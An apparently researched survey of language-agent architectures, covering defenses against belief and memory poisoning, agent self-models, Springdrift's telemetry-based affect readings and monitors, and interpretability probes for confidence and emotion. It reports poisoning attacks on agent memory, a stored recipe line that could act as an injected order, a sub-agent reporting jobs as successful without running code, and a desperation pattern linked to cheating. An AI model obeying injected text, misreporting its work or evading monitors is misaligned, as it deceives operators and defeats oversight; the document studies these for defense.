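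3. Commit: the system accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for further checks or rejects it, and logs the decision.

The system won't commit a change if its evidence quality, Q, is below a minimum. Otherwise, the largest change it allows is:

limit = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Here u is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, r measures pressure in the message, such as urgency or emotional framing, and η sets the scale. Suppose a message would raise a belief's strength by 0.5, with η at 1, Q at 0.8, u at 0.2 and r at 0. The limit is 0.64, so the system applies the full change. If heavy use of urgency raises r to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.32, and the system cuts the change to that amount.

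The formula allows an uncertain belief to change less than a settled one, although good evidence should usually change it more. When the agent is very unsure, with u at 0.9, the limit with no pressure falls to 0.08.

Li and colleagues built a prototype and tested it against 240 attacks, each spread over four rounds. Some attacks repeated claims from a shared source, and others used a trusted source whose claims gradually drifted. An agent built on GPT-4o mini stored 74 unsafe updates when nothing checked its decisions. It stored 24 with a list of verified sources, 20 with a classifier that scored sources, and none with the full system. The full system also let through all 219 harmless updates that the agent had authorised.

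When Li and colleagues removed two checks together, one for shared sources and one for changes that add up to more than the evidence supports, the number of unsafe updates went back up to 74. This result doesn't separate the effects of the two checks. The attacks also closely matched what these checks detect. The researchers leave forged sources and corrupted registries for later tests.

Another test used 1,013 deceptive requests that combined text and images. An automatic judge rated 67.92% of the model's direct responses unsafe. The prototype reduced this to 8.19% while wrongly blocking 25 of 1,013 harmless cases. A simpler check by a language model let through only 3.65% but wrongly blocked 254 harmless cases. These figures depend on the judge, and a second model agreed with it only about 82% of the time. In a third test, the prototype stopped every attack that had led an agent to choose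 a malicious tool, but so did a plain list of trusted tools.

### A self-model with outside sources

An agent also needs sound records about itself, and a language model can easily produce a convincing but false account of its own history and abilities. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a self-model in which the language model can interpret the important fields and suggest changes, but only outside services can write to those fields. Yang defines self-awareness by function and makes no claim about consciousness.

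| Field | Where its value comes from | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Signed manifests, which are files whose signature reveals any later change | The owner may have granted the wrong permissions |
| Current task | The scheduler's records | The task may have changed without an update |
| Competence | Hidden tests and verified results | The tests may not resemble the next task |
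| History | Tamper-evident logs, in which altering an old entry leaves a trace | An entry may have been false from the start |

Signatures and logs can establish who wrote an entry and that it hasn't changed, but not that it is true. The last column reflects this general limit and is not part of Yang's proposal.

For competence, Yang suggests estimating the chance of success on each type of task as α/(α + β), where α counts successes and β counts failures. If both counts start at 1, an agent with 18 verified successes and 2 failures has an estimate of 19/22, or about 86%. Results from less similar tasks or less reliable evaluators would count for less. After a major change to the model or its tools, the estimate should decay or the agent should take new tests, because the old results came from a different system.

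Yang's design would also label each important claim as observed, retrieved, computed, inferred, assumed, unknown or conflicting, which makes it harder for a guess to turn into a remembered fact. A separate service authorises each action, so an agent that misreads its permissions still can't exceed them. Competence has weaker protection, because an agent might ignore a low estimate and attempt the task anyway. Yang reports no implementation.

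### An approval that went out of date

Suppose a manager approves an order on Monday. A purchasing agent stores "order 12, approved, yes" and plans to email the vendor on Wednesday. On Tuesday the manager withdraws the approval in the company's purchasing system, which doesn't notify the agent. On Wednesday the agent loads the stored entry in a new session and sends the email.

| Check | Would it stop the email? | Why |
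|---|---|---|
| A rule against ordering without approval | No | The rule tests the stored belief, which is still "yes" |
| A guilt variable | No | It rises only after someone discovers the mistake |
| A tamper-evident log | No | Nobody has altered the entry |
| An evidence check on changes of belief | No | The belief was sound on Monday and hasn't changed since |
| An expiry time of one day on the approval | Yes, if the model respects it | The agent has to look up the approval again |
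| A short-lived credential for each order | Yes, if it depends on current approval | The purchasing system won't issue one |

The expiry time works without any notification, but the designer has to choose it well. If approvals lasted a week, the email would still go out, and if they lasted a minute, the agent would spend much of its time checking them. The credential is more robust because it blocks the email even if the model ignores the date. The checks that catch this failure come from the two designs presented without experiments, expiry times from Shen's and short-lived credentials from Yang's.

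Shen suggests measuring the share of an agent's active beliefs that it wrongly treats as valid or invalid. Suppose an agent has 50 beliefs and 10 go out of date between sessions. If it still relies on 6 of those and wrongly discards 2 of the other 40, its error rate is 8/50, or 16%. Running the same agent with and without expiry times would show whether they lower that rate, and counting the emails it sends on withdrawn approvals would show whether they change what it does.

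## Explicit state around a language model

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so information about earlier events reaches it only through its prompt. If a manager approves an order on Monday, a session on Wednesday starts without that information unless another program has saved it. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a weakness and finds that newer memory systems help agents retain more, but that the memory stays largely outside the model. This makes inspection easier, because whatever the outside program stores is explicit state. That state can include confidence, affect and norms as well as facts about the task.

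### The loop

Most of these agents repeat the same few steps. For the kitchen robot, they might be:

1. The program loads the stored state: the door is closed, the hand is empty, three dishes remain, and two of the last five actions failed.
2. It writes this into the prompt, along with the goal, the available tools and perhaps some retrieved memories.
3. The model replies with text that includes an action, such as "open door".
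4. The program carries out the action or blocks it.
5. The program updates the state from the result and starts again.

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, describe the usual agent as a model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow. They argue that it usually lacks a part that monitors the whole run and intervenes when the run is going badly. Retry loops come closest, but they tend to revise one answer and leave the rest of the run unchanged. The robot's count of recent failures is a start, but the program only shows it to the model.

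Variable names matter more with a language model than in Soar. Replacing "door" with "x17" throughout a Soar agent doesn't change its behavior, but a language model interprets "door" using what it learned in training, so the same replacement could change what it does. For the same reason, "desperation: 80%" and "three responses rejected" might lead to different actions, even if the program computed the first from the second. When a designer picks an emotion word for a variable, that word is therefore part of the model's input as well as a label for engineers.

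### CoALA

In 2023 Sumers and colleagues placed this loop in the history of cognitive architectures with a framework called CoALA, short for their paper's title, "Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents". They start from the fact that production systems and language models both turn one string into another. When a model continues a prompt X with text Y, it in effect applies the rule "X becomes X followed by Y". The model assigns a probability to each possible Y, so they call it a probabilistic production system.

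On this view, common prompting methods are short sequences of productions. To answer a question using an encyclopedia, a program adds a relevant passage to the question, then the model adds an answer. In self-critique, the model adds an answer, then a criticism of it, then a second answer. Someone has to decide when each step happens, a job the decision cycle does in Soar.

CoALA therefore borrows Soar's memories and its decision procedure, in which the agent repeatedly chooses whether to act on the outside world or on its own memory. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) summarises this procedure as propose, evaluate, select and execute, and objects that CoALA doesn't specify how people should oversee such an agent or how several agents should work together.

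*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* uses the CoALA framework mainly to sort existing agents and suggest new ones. An agent can fit the framework without having Soar's safeguards. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that Soar and ACT-R were closed systems. Their designers could rely on firm boundaries between types of memory, so a skill could not silently corrupt a record of the past. Much of the recent work the survey covers rebuilds these types of memory without the boundaries. In a prompt, a stored fact, an old conversation and an instruction are all text. If the kitchen robot saves a recipe containing the sentence "always leave the refrigerator open", the program may file it as a fact, but the model could still read it as an order.

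### Joining language models to older architectures

Other researchers have kept an older architecture and added a language model to it. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) puts a Soar agent at the centre. The language model turns a person's words into symbols the agent can use, supplies common-sense knowledge, and turns the agent's symbols back into words. Decisions stay in Soar, where an engineer can follow them, but a mistranslated instruction would look like any other entry in the agent's working memory. When the paper appeared, the project had done little to integrate a language model with this agent.

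*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes three ways for an architecture to get knowledge from a language model. A program can put the model's answers in a store that the agent consults later, the agent can query the model directly and extract structured data from the reply, or the model can write code that runs as part of the agent. *NL2GenSym* (2025) takes the last approach, using a language model to write Soar rules from plain-language descriptions. An engineer can read a generated rule before the agent uses it, but as the missionaries puzzle showed, a rule can look sensible and still fail in combination with others.

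Knowledge can also move from the architecture to the model. The paper on vision-language-action models describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gave records of ACT-R's decisions to Llama-2, a language model with 13 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values to predict ACT-R's decisions, then trained the model and classifier together on ACT-R's expert decisions. This makes the knowledge harder to inspect, because it starts as named chunks and rules and ends up as a learned representation.

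In BDI agents, a language model can replace the exact matching of beliefs to plans. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which keeps the usual reasoning cycle but stores plans in a restricted form of English. NatBDI uses a language inference model to check whether the agent's beliefs imply "the door is closed", instead of looking for the exact belief door(closed). A belief such as "someone has shut the fridge" could then trigger the right plan without an extra rule.

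The drawback is that part of the interpreter is now a neural network. To run a model checker on such an agent, engineers could treat the network's verdicts as outside inputs and check every combination. As with sensor reports, the proof wouldn't show that the verdicts are right. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) cites, among other methods, the use of language models to write new plans while the agent runs. This undermines a proof just as learning does.

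Some designs borrow a single mechanism. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) adapts ACT-R's idea that related items raise a memory's activation. It describes an existing system, SYNAPSE, that spreads activation through a network of memories for a fixed number of steps and produces a ranked list. In the proposed design, a retrieved memory can also cue a further search, and the system checks whether the agent is allowed to use a memory before scoring it. *PsychoAgent* (2026) adds an emotional score to retrieval, much as the core-affect model added valuation and arousal to ACT-R. The score affects only the choice among memories that are relevant to the topic.

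*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* compares ten older cognitive architectures with 42 recent systems and grades each correspondence from resemblance to a mechanism that learns from experience. Many parts of the older architectures appear in at least one recent system. Different systems classify tool errors and choose a recovery, make a reversible copy of the task, or change their later behaviour after a failure. None of the systems reviewed combines these as Soar does, by recording a particular type of impasse, solving it in a protected substate and turning the solution into a rule with the right conditions.

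The review finds a similar gap for BDI. Some hybrids have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions that control what the agent does, but none has a general mechanism for continuing, suspending, delegating and dropping a commitment. The review also warns that a control mechanism needs a rule for when the state changes and what follows, so a saved checkpoint isn't enough. Its grades are provisional because one person assigned them and nobody has yet repeated the grading independently.

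Any architecture built around a language model needs a way to compute the value of each state variable. An inspector can recompute a value that comes from a fixed formula, but not one that the model generates without a formula.

### Affect from the words of a conversation

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) presents a method meant to keep a chatbot from switching abruptly between warmth and coldness. A program outside the model stores valence, arousal and dominance, and describes them in each prompt. It estimates them by applying VADER, a sentiment analyser that scores text using a fixed list of words, to the latest exchange. The overall sentiment score becomes the valence, its absolute value becomes the arousal, and the difference between the positive and negative scores becomes the dominance.

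All three numbers therefore measure how positive or negative the words are. None of them depends on whether the agent is in control, which is what dominance usually means. A sympathetic reply about a terrible accident could score as negative because of the words it has to use.

The program combines the new estimate, â, with the stored state, a. The simpler rule, called first-order, is:

a(t+1) = a(t) + α × (â(t) − a(t))

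The constant α sets how far the state moves towards the estimate. A second-order rule adds a velocity, u, so that the state tends to keep moving in its current direction:

u(t+1) = μ × u(t) + (1 − μ) × (â(t) − a(t))

a(t+1) = a(t) + u(t+1)

A higher μ means more inertia. Suppose the state and velocity start at zero, and the estimate is −0.5 for three hostile turns and +0.5 for three friendly ones. After each turn, the rules give these values:

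| Turn | Estimate | First-order, α = 1 | Second-order, μ = 0.8 | Second-order, μ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.44 | −0.14 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.39 | −0.17 |
| 5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 6 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.13 | −0.13 |

With μ at 0.95, the state is still getting worse after the conversation has turned friendly. With α at 1, the first-order rule replaces the old state with the latest estimate.

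Subaharan used α = 1 in the experiment. A small, 7-billion-parameter language model took part in a scripted philosophical conversation of 25 turns, which became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Each condition had five runs. In the stateless condition, the program computed the estimate but didn't put it in the next prompt. A run counted as recovered if valence rose above zero at any point after its lowest value. The other measure, hysteresis, was the area between the falling and rising parts of the valence curve.

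| Condition | Runs that recovered | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| First-order, α = 1 | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
| Second-order, μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| Second-order, μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

Subaharan concludes that keeping a state over time makes recovery possible, and that too much inertia prevents it. The second conclusion follows fairly directly from the update rule, as the example above shows. The first doesn't follow from the comparison, because the "first-order" state was only the last estimate and carried nothing over from earlier turns. That condition differed from the stateless one in that the model saw the estimate in its prompt. The hysteresis of 4.36 can't indicate stored memory either.

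Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Subaharan leaves error bars off the hysteresis chart because the runs in each condition varied little or not at all, although the model's replies were random. This low variation suggests that the estimates came mostly from the user's scripted lines. But the stateless condition used the same script and analyser, and its valence stayed near zero throughout.

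A more basic problem is that recovery is measured from the stored variable, not the chatbot's replies. A run counts as recovered if valence rises from −0.2 to 0.1, even if a reader would find the replies no warmer. Subaharan compared replies to one prompt under different fixed settings and noticed differences in tone, so the numbers in the prompt probably have some effect. To show that inertia prevents abrupt changes in the replies, a study would need people to rate them without knowing the conditions.

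### Affect from a record of failures

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a program that keeps an agent running for weeks, with email, scheduled work and specialist sub-agents. The program computes affect from telemetry, the automatic record of what the agent did, including tool calls, failures and retries. Before each cycle, it adds a block of state to the prompt. This block, which Brady calls the sensorium, contains the time, the queue of work, recent success rates and the condition of any sub-agents, so the model doesn't have to make a tool call to get this information.

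When Anthropic researchers linked a desperation-like pattern inside a model to cheating on tasks, Brady added five readings meant to catch similar pressure from outside. Each runs from 0 to 100:

| Reading | How the program computes it |
|---|---|
| Desperation | 20, 40 or 60 for repeated attempts with a failed tool; 15 or 30 for rejections by safety checks; 10 for each consecutive cycle with failures, up to five; 40 × the tool failure rate; 30, 55 or 80 for consecutive rejected responses |
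| Calm | Moves 15% of the way each cycle towards a target of 85, less 15 per tool failure and 20 per rejection, with a further deduction for sub-agent failures |
| Confidence | 40 × the rate of finding a relevant past case + 40 × the recent success rate + 20 × the tool success rate |
| Frustration | 50 × the tool failure rate + 15 for each response the checks send back for changes + 30 × the sub-agent failure rate + 20 × budget pressure |
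| Pressure | 0.45 × desperation + 0.25 × frustration + 0.15 × (100 − confidence) + 0.15 × (100 − calm) |

The model sees the results as a single line. Brady's sample has desperation at 34%, calm at 61%, confidence at 58%, frustration at 22% and pressure at 31%. By the stated weights, pressure should be:

0.45 × 34 + 0.25 × 22 + 0.15 × 42 + 0.15 × 39 = 32.95

That rounds to 33. Rounding in the other four readings could change the result by at most half a point, so either the sample or the published weights must differ from the program that Brady ran. An inspector could find this small discrepancy only because the formula is fixed and public.

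The confidence reading does not estimate whether the agent's answer is right. A search that returns the wrong page without an error counts as a successful tool call. The inputs can also be wrong. On March 18, 2026, Springdrift's agent examined five jobs it had given to its coding sub-agent and found that four had been marked successful, although the sub-agent had only written about the code and never run any. Any reading that counted those jobs as successes would have been too favourable.

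On April 5 a bug made the check on finished responses reject every one, even one-word acknowledgements. Desperation rose from 0 to 80% over two cycles and pressure reached 50%, while calm stayed at 83%. Brady argues that high desperation with stable calm correctly indicated a sudden fault rather than a steady decline.

The formula for calm supports a weaker conclusion. If calm starts at 85 and the agent has one rejection in a cycle, the target is 65 and calm falls only to 82. Ten such cycles in a row would bring it down to about 69. So calm would still have been high two cycles into almost any problem, even one that led to a long decline. The operator could tell from the readings that something had recently begun to go wrong, but needed other information to find the cause. The agent identified the faulty check in its own log entry, and the operator found and fixed the bug.

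Brady also acknowledges that none of the readings will change if the model is under some internal pressure but its tools work and the checks accept its responses. The readings would therefore miss an agent that cuts corners and produces clean-looking work, which is the case Brady most wants to detect.

### What the readings may change

The agent's instructions give it seven options when the readings are high, including narrowing the task, writing down what it knows, asking the operator and doing nothing. None is required, so the readings affect the agent's behavior only if the model takes them into account.

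An earlier version of Springdrift let affect adjust the thresholds of the safety checks. Brady removed this because an agent under pressure needs stricter checks, and one that could relax them could take the shortcuts that the readings are meant to expose. For similar reasons, high pressure can't switch the agent to a more powerful model. Switching would raise costs and make the agent's behaviour less predictable.

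The thresholds aren't completely fixed, however. A separate component watches for patterns such as repeated rejections and can make the checks stricter by multiplying every threshold by 0.85. Unlike the design Brady abandoned, the adjustment can only err on the side of caution. But on April 5, it would have tightened a check that was already rejecting acceptable responses.

### Norms as a table of priorities

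Springdrift's safety checks begin with a score for how far a proposed action departs from what the operator wants. Each concern has an importance and a magnitude:

score = sum of (importance × magnitude) / the highest possible sum

Brady's example is a debugging email to someone outside the organisation. It contains internal web addresses (5 × 4) and system details (4 × 5), its tone is unprofessional (3 × 4) and it doesn't suit the recipient (4 × 3). It exposes no passwords (5 × 0). These products add up to 64 out of a possible 125, or 0.51. This is just above the email agent's limit of 0.50, so the program blocks the email.

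Actions that score below a lower threshold go ahead. For the rest, the program compares the norms behind the user's request with the operator's norms, which the operator has written in a file the agent can't change while it runs. Each norm has a level, such as legal or professional, and a strength: required, recommended or indifferent. The norm at the higher level takes precedence, or the stronger norm if both are at the same level. A required norm at the ethical level is absolute. A second set of rules turns the results into a verdict to accept, revise or prohibit the action, and the program logs every rule it used.

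The scheme allows 84 possible norms. Brady compared all 7,056 pairs and got an answer for each one, with no inconsistencies. This is a stronger guarantee than a language model could give, but it covers only the comparison. When the program checks a tool call, a language model always supplies the scores. If the model overlooked both the internal addresses and the system details in the debugging email, the score would fall to 24/125, or 0.19, and the email would go out without any comparison of norms.

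Two of Brady's examples also seem to apply one rule in opposite ways. In the first, a user asks the agent to send a client an unreviewed report. A legal-level norm gives the operator authority over such reports, and because it outranks the request, the request is prohibited. In the second, a user asks for research on EU regulation for an internal briefing. A legal-level norm outranks this request too, but Brady says the rule applies only when a user's norm overrides a legal one, so the research goes ahead. On that reading, the rule wouldn't have blocked the report either. A harmless request would normally score too low to reach this stage, so the ambiguity might go unnoticed in use. Running every pair can't reveal it, because the program would be just as consistent under one reading as the other.

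### One agent and one operator

Brady's main evidence comes from a single agent that worked for one person on 19 of 23 days. Its log contains 494 entries about completed cycles, of which 383 were successes, 97 partial successes and 14 failures. From these, Brady selected five episodes to illustrate what the design makes possible.

In one case, the agent discovered that a sub-agent's questions were entering its input as if the operator had typed them. *Always-On Agents* describes this missing boundary, and Brady fixed it by having sub-agents return structured results instead. In another, the agent compared two records of the same events and found that its stored state wrongly showed cycles as pending, with no text processed, although their tools had run.

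These are useful examples of an agent working from its own records, but Brady calls them anecdotal and didn't check how often the agent's diagnoses were wrong. Brady also didn't remove any component to see what it contributed, so the agent might have found the same bugs from the logs without the sensorium or the affect readings.

The logs are the best-supported part of the design. The program adds to them without deleting anything and saves a copy of the agent's whole state every five minutes by default, so an engineer can recover what the agent had stored at almost any point. The model may not have received all of that information, because the prompt has a budget of 8,000 characters for it. When there is too much, the program shortens or drops the less important parts, but it always keeps the agent's identity and the sensorium.

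Stored facts also lose confidence with age:

confidence now = original confidence × 2^(−days/30)

This helps with information that gradually becomes unreliable, but less with information that changes suddenly. If the purchasing agent's manager approved an order on Monday and withdrew the approval on Tuesday, the approval would still have 95% of its original confidence on Wednesday, so the agent would probably still send the email.

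### Affect that the model reports

A designer can also have the language model generate the affect values. *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) simulates crowds of 10 to 26 people, using a language model for the appraisal that EMA and the Soar maze agent did with formulas. About every three seconds, the model receives a prompt for each simulated person describing their personality, goal, current valence and arousal, recent memories, and what they can see and hear. It returns a structured record with a target valence and arousal, facial expression, gesture, sound, way of moving, short private explanation and note for memory.

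The program then moves the stored affect halfway to the target:

new value = 0.5 × current value + 0.5 × target

If someone's valence is 0 and the model returns a target of −0.8 twice, the stored value goes to −0.4 and then to −0.6. An inspector therefore needs a log of the targets as well as the stored values to see what the model returned.

No rule copies emotion from one person to another, but each person can see how the others look and behave. Durupinar tested whether emotion would spread this way. In one scenario, 26 people stood along a narrow lane 80 metres long, with four panicking people at one end. Over 30 runs, 97% of the others who started within 12 metres of the panic became alarmed at some point. The figure fell to 69%, 31%, 21% and 15% in successive 12-metre bands. The alarm spread at roughly one metre per second.

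The evidence from an evacuation is less clear. People with alarmed neighbours had lower valence than people with calm ones (−0.37 against −0.22). But when Durupinar looked only at changes within each run and allowed for elapsed time, a neighbour's alarm no longer predicted a person's next change in affect. The situation may have frightened everyone more as it went on, whatever their neighbours did.

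These results show that the reported numbers respond to what the model reads, but they don't show how much the stored numbers affect behaviour. The model chooses a person's movement and valence in the same reply, and the format doesn't force the two to agree, so a person could have a pleasant valence and flee. If an engineer overwrote the valence after a reply, the new value couldn't affect the person's movement until the model read it in its next prompt.

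Unlike a formula, the model can use the whole situation, which would help in cases like the broken bowl, where a robot has to judge who was responsible. But nobody can recompute the model's answer by hand, and the answer depends on which model the designer uses. Durupinar tried four models and found that they differed in how strongly a person's assigned personality affected the appraisal, which influenced whether emotion spread at all. Changing the prompt's wording or the output's randomness had much less effect.

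Replacing the model may therefore change what a valence of −0.4 indicates, which is a version of Shen's interface volatility. The private explanation in each record can help an engineer spot an odd appraisal, but it comes from the same reply as the number, so their agreement is not independent evidence that either is accurate.

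## Confidence and emotion inside a neural network

Springdrift's affect readings can't detect anything that happens only inside its language model. Researchers with access to a model's weights can record every number the network computes, but they have to work out which numbers represent confidence or desperation.

### Directions, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the neural activation, and revises the list in dozens of successive layers. A mechanism called attention lets the model bring in information from earlier tokens. The final layer's activation determines the probabilities for the next token.

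Each activation is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and many concepts correspond to directions in that space. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) lists directions that researchers had already found for refusal, flattery and other properties.

Suppose a layer had only two units, and its activations averaged (5, 5) when the model read stories about desperate people and (2, 1) when it read other stories. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

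A probe can score a new activation by how far it lies along this direction. The score is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. The desperate stories average 7 and the others 2, so the midpoint, 4.5, is a natural threshold. An activation of (4, 3) scores 4.8 and counts as desperate. An activation of (6, 0) scores 3.6 and doesn't, although its first unit is more active, because the score depends on both units.

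Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) changes the activation (6, 0) to (7.2, 1.6) and raises its score from 3.6 to 5.6. If the model then behaves differently, the direction can affect behaviour. If its behaviour stays the same, the probe may have found information that the network doesn't use at that point. This is the same test as overwriting the thermostat's stored entry, except that it changes the activation along a direction.

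The two units can also hold a second feature, such as formal language, along (0.8, −0.6). This direction is at right angles to the first, so making a text more formal wouldn't change its desperation score. A third feature has to overlap with at least one of the other two. If "text about money" lies along (1, 0), a bank statement with an activation of (5, 0) gets a desperation score of 3, even though the text expresses no desperation.

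Real layers have thousands of units, and a space that large has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Most features are absent from any given text, so small overlaps between their directions seldom matter. A network can therefore hold more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. As a result, a probe may respond to a feature that merely overlaps with the intended one, as it did with the bank statement.

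### Where a stated confidence comes from

A language model asked how sure it is of an answer might assess the answer only then, or it might retrieve an assessment it made as soon as it finished writing the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google DeepMind, where all six researchers work.

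Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break and then instructions for rating confidence, ending in a colon. A language model reads from left to right, so its activation at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow. If information there affects the rating, the model must have computed it before the request. The researchers intervened at single positions:

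| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Final colon, just before the rating | Token after the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards high or low confidence | Rating changes, most in layers 21–25 | Rating changes, most in layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Erase the answer, then restore one original activation | Partial recovery, peaking at layer 25 | Almost full recovery, after layer 30 | No recovery |
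| Replace the activation with an average one | Partial disruption, peaking at layer 25 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 | No effect |
| Swap in the activation from another question | Rating moves towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | Same effect in later layers | No effect |

The swap shows that the line break stores more than the answer. When the researchers put an activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between questions of similar confidence had much less effect.

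They then blocked attention between particular positions. When the final colon couldn't attend to the question or answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its attention to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings with a short prompt but had no effect with the long prompt, perhaps because the information could still reach the colon through the hundred or more tokens in between.

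So the model mostly retrieves an assessment it has already made. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this assessment is a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, not just a summary of how probable each token of the answer was. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. (Another analysis in the paper gives about 75% for the line break.) Such an evaluation would differ from Clarion's relative strength, which measures confidence using the same support that selects the answer.

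Gemma's stated confidence is a separate evaluation of its answer and contains information beyond the average token probability. It was still worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average token probability.

The probes could also recover information about confidence and correctness at positions where steering had no effect, including the token just after the line break. An analyst who relied only on probes would therefore have found "confidence" in many places that don't influence the rating.

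The line break played the same role with maths and multiple-choice questions, and in another model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Most of the tests gave similar results in Magistral Small, which reasons at length before it answers. But averaging out the line break's activation had little effect in that model, because the reasoning text also carried information about confidence. The partial recoveries in Gemma suggest that it too has other ways to produce a rating.

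### Predicting an agent's success

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried to predict from activations whether an agent would complete a whole task. They used three small coding models, 200 Bash command-line tasks, 1,014 SQL database queries and 971 Python problems. An agent had up to ten turns per task and received feedback after each action.

Mammen and colleagues compared four methods:

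- Token probability: the average probability of the tokens the agent wrote.
- Probability pattern: 48 measures of how those probabilities varied over the run, a method from earlier researchers.
- Activation change: 28 measures of how the model's activations moved between observations, reasoning and actions.
- Action probe: the final-layer activation at the end of each action, averaged over the run.

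For each method, they trained a simple classifier on some tasks and tested it on others from the same set. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model and task | Agent's success rate | Token probability | Probability pattern | Activation change | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
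| Qwen 14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

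In every row, one of the two internal methods did best, including on the Brier score. The advantage comes mainly from the action probe, which beat the probability pattern in eight of nine rows, while the measures of activation change did so in only five.

The improvement over always predicting the average success rate varied. For Qwen 14B on SQL, that constant prediction would give a Brier score of about 0.205, and the action probe reduced this to 0.144. For DeepSeek on Bash, it would give about 0.174, and the best internal method scored 0.162.

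The internal methods did less well on calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, and were best in only three of the nine cases. For DeepSeek on Bash, token probability had a calibration error of just 0.006, but its AUROC was slightly below chance. Like the kitchen robot that always reports 0.6, it was well calibrated but couldn't identify the failures.

Mammen and colleagues suggest using the action probe to catch failures while an agent is working, since it needs almost no extra computation. However, their scores use activations averaged over all the actions in a run except the final submit command. The scores therefore measure how well a probe can assess finished work, but not how early it could detect a failure. The probe also needs tasks with known outcomes, and the researchers did not test whether a probe trained on SQL would work on Python.

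The study also doesn't include steering, so the probe may be detecting something that doesn't affect the agent's actions. Part of the probe's success could come from features of the task or from error messages in the model's input. That wouldn't matter to an engineer who only wants to know which runs to check, but it matters for the title's question about whether agents know when they succeed.

### Vectors for 171 emotions

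Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked for emotion concepts in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with 171 words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and made a vector for each:

1. Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character feeling the emotion, without naming it or using a direct synonym.
2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
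3. They averaged the results over all 1,200 stories for that emotion and subtracted the average across emotions.
4. They removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably reflected something else.

Because Claude wrote the stories, each vector reflects what the model associates with the emotion. The researchers therefore also tested the vectors on other text. In one test, a user mentions taking a dose of Tylenol, and only the number changes between prompts. According to Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, the "afraid" score rises and the "calm" score falls as the dose becomes life-threatening, which wouldn't happen if the vectors responded only to frightening words.

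The vectors vary mainly along two axes, which correspond roughly to valence and arousal and correlate with human ratings of the same emotions at 0.81 and 0.66, respectively. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a much simpler model of word meanings might show the same structure.

The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, whereas the Soar agent's mood in the mazes carried over from one cycle to the next. While the model reads a message from a frightened user, the score may reflect the user's fear, but at the last token before Claude's reply, it reflects the tone of the reply. Scores at that token correlated with scores during the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.

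The model uses the same vectors to represent the emotions of Claude, the user and characters in stories. It also has a separate set for the other speaker's emotion, almost at right angles to the first. Neither set is specific to Claude.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state in the model by training a classifier on dialogues in which a speaker has an emotion but hides it or talks about something else. The classifier identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But when it was run on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. The researchers therefore found no good evidence of a persistent state, though the model could still use attention to recover an earlier emotion when relevant.

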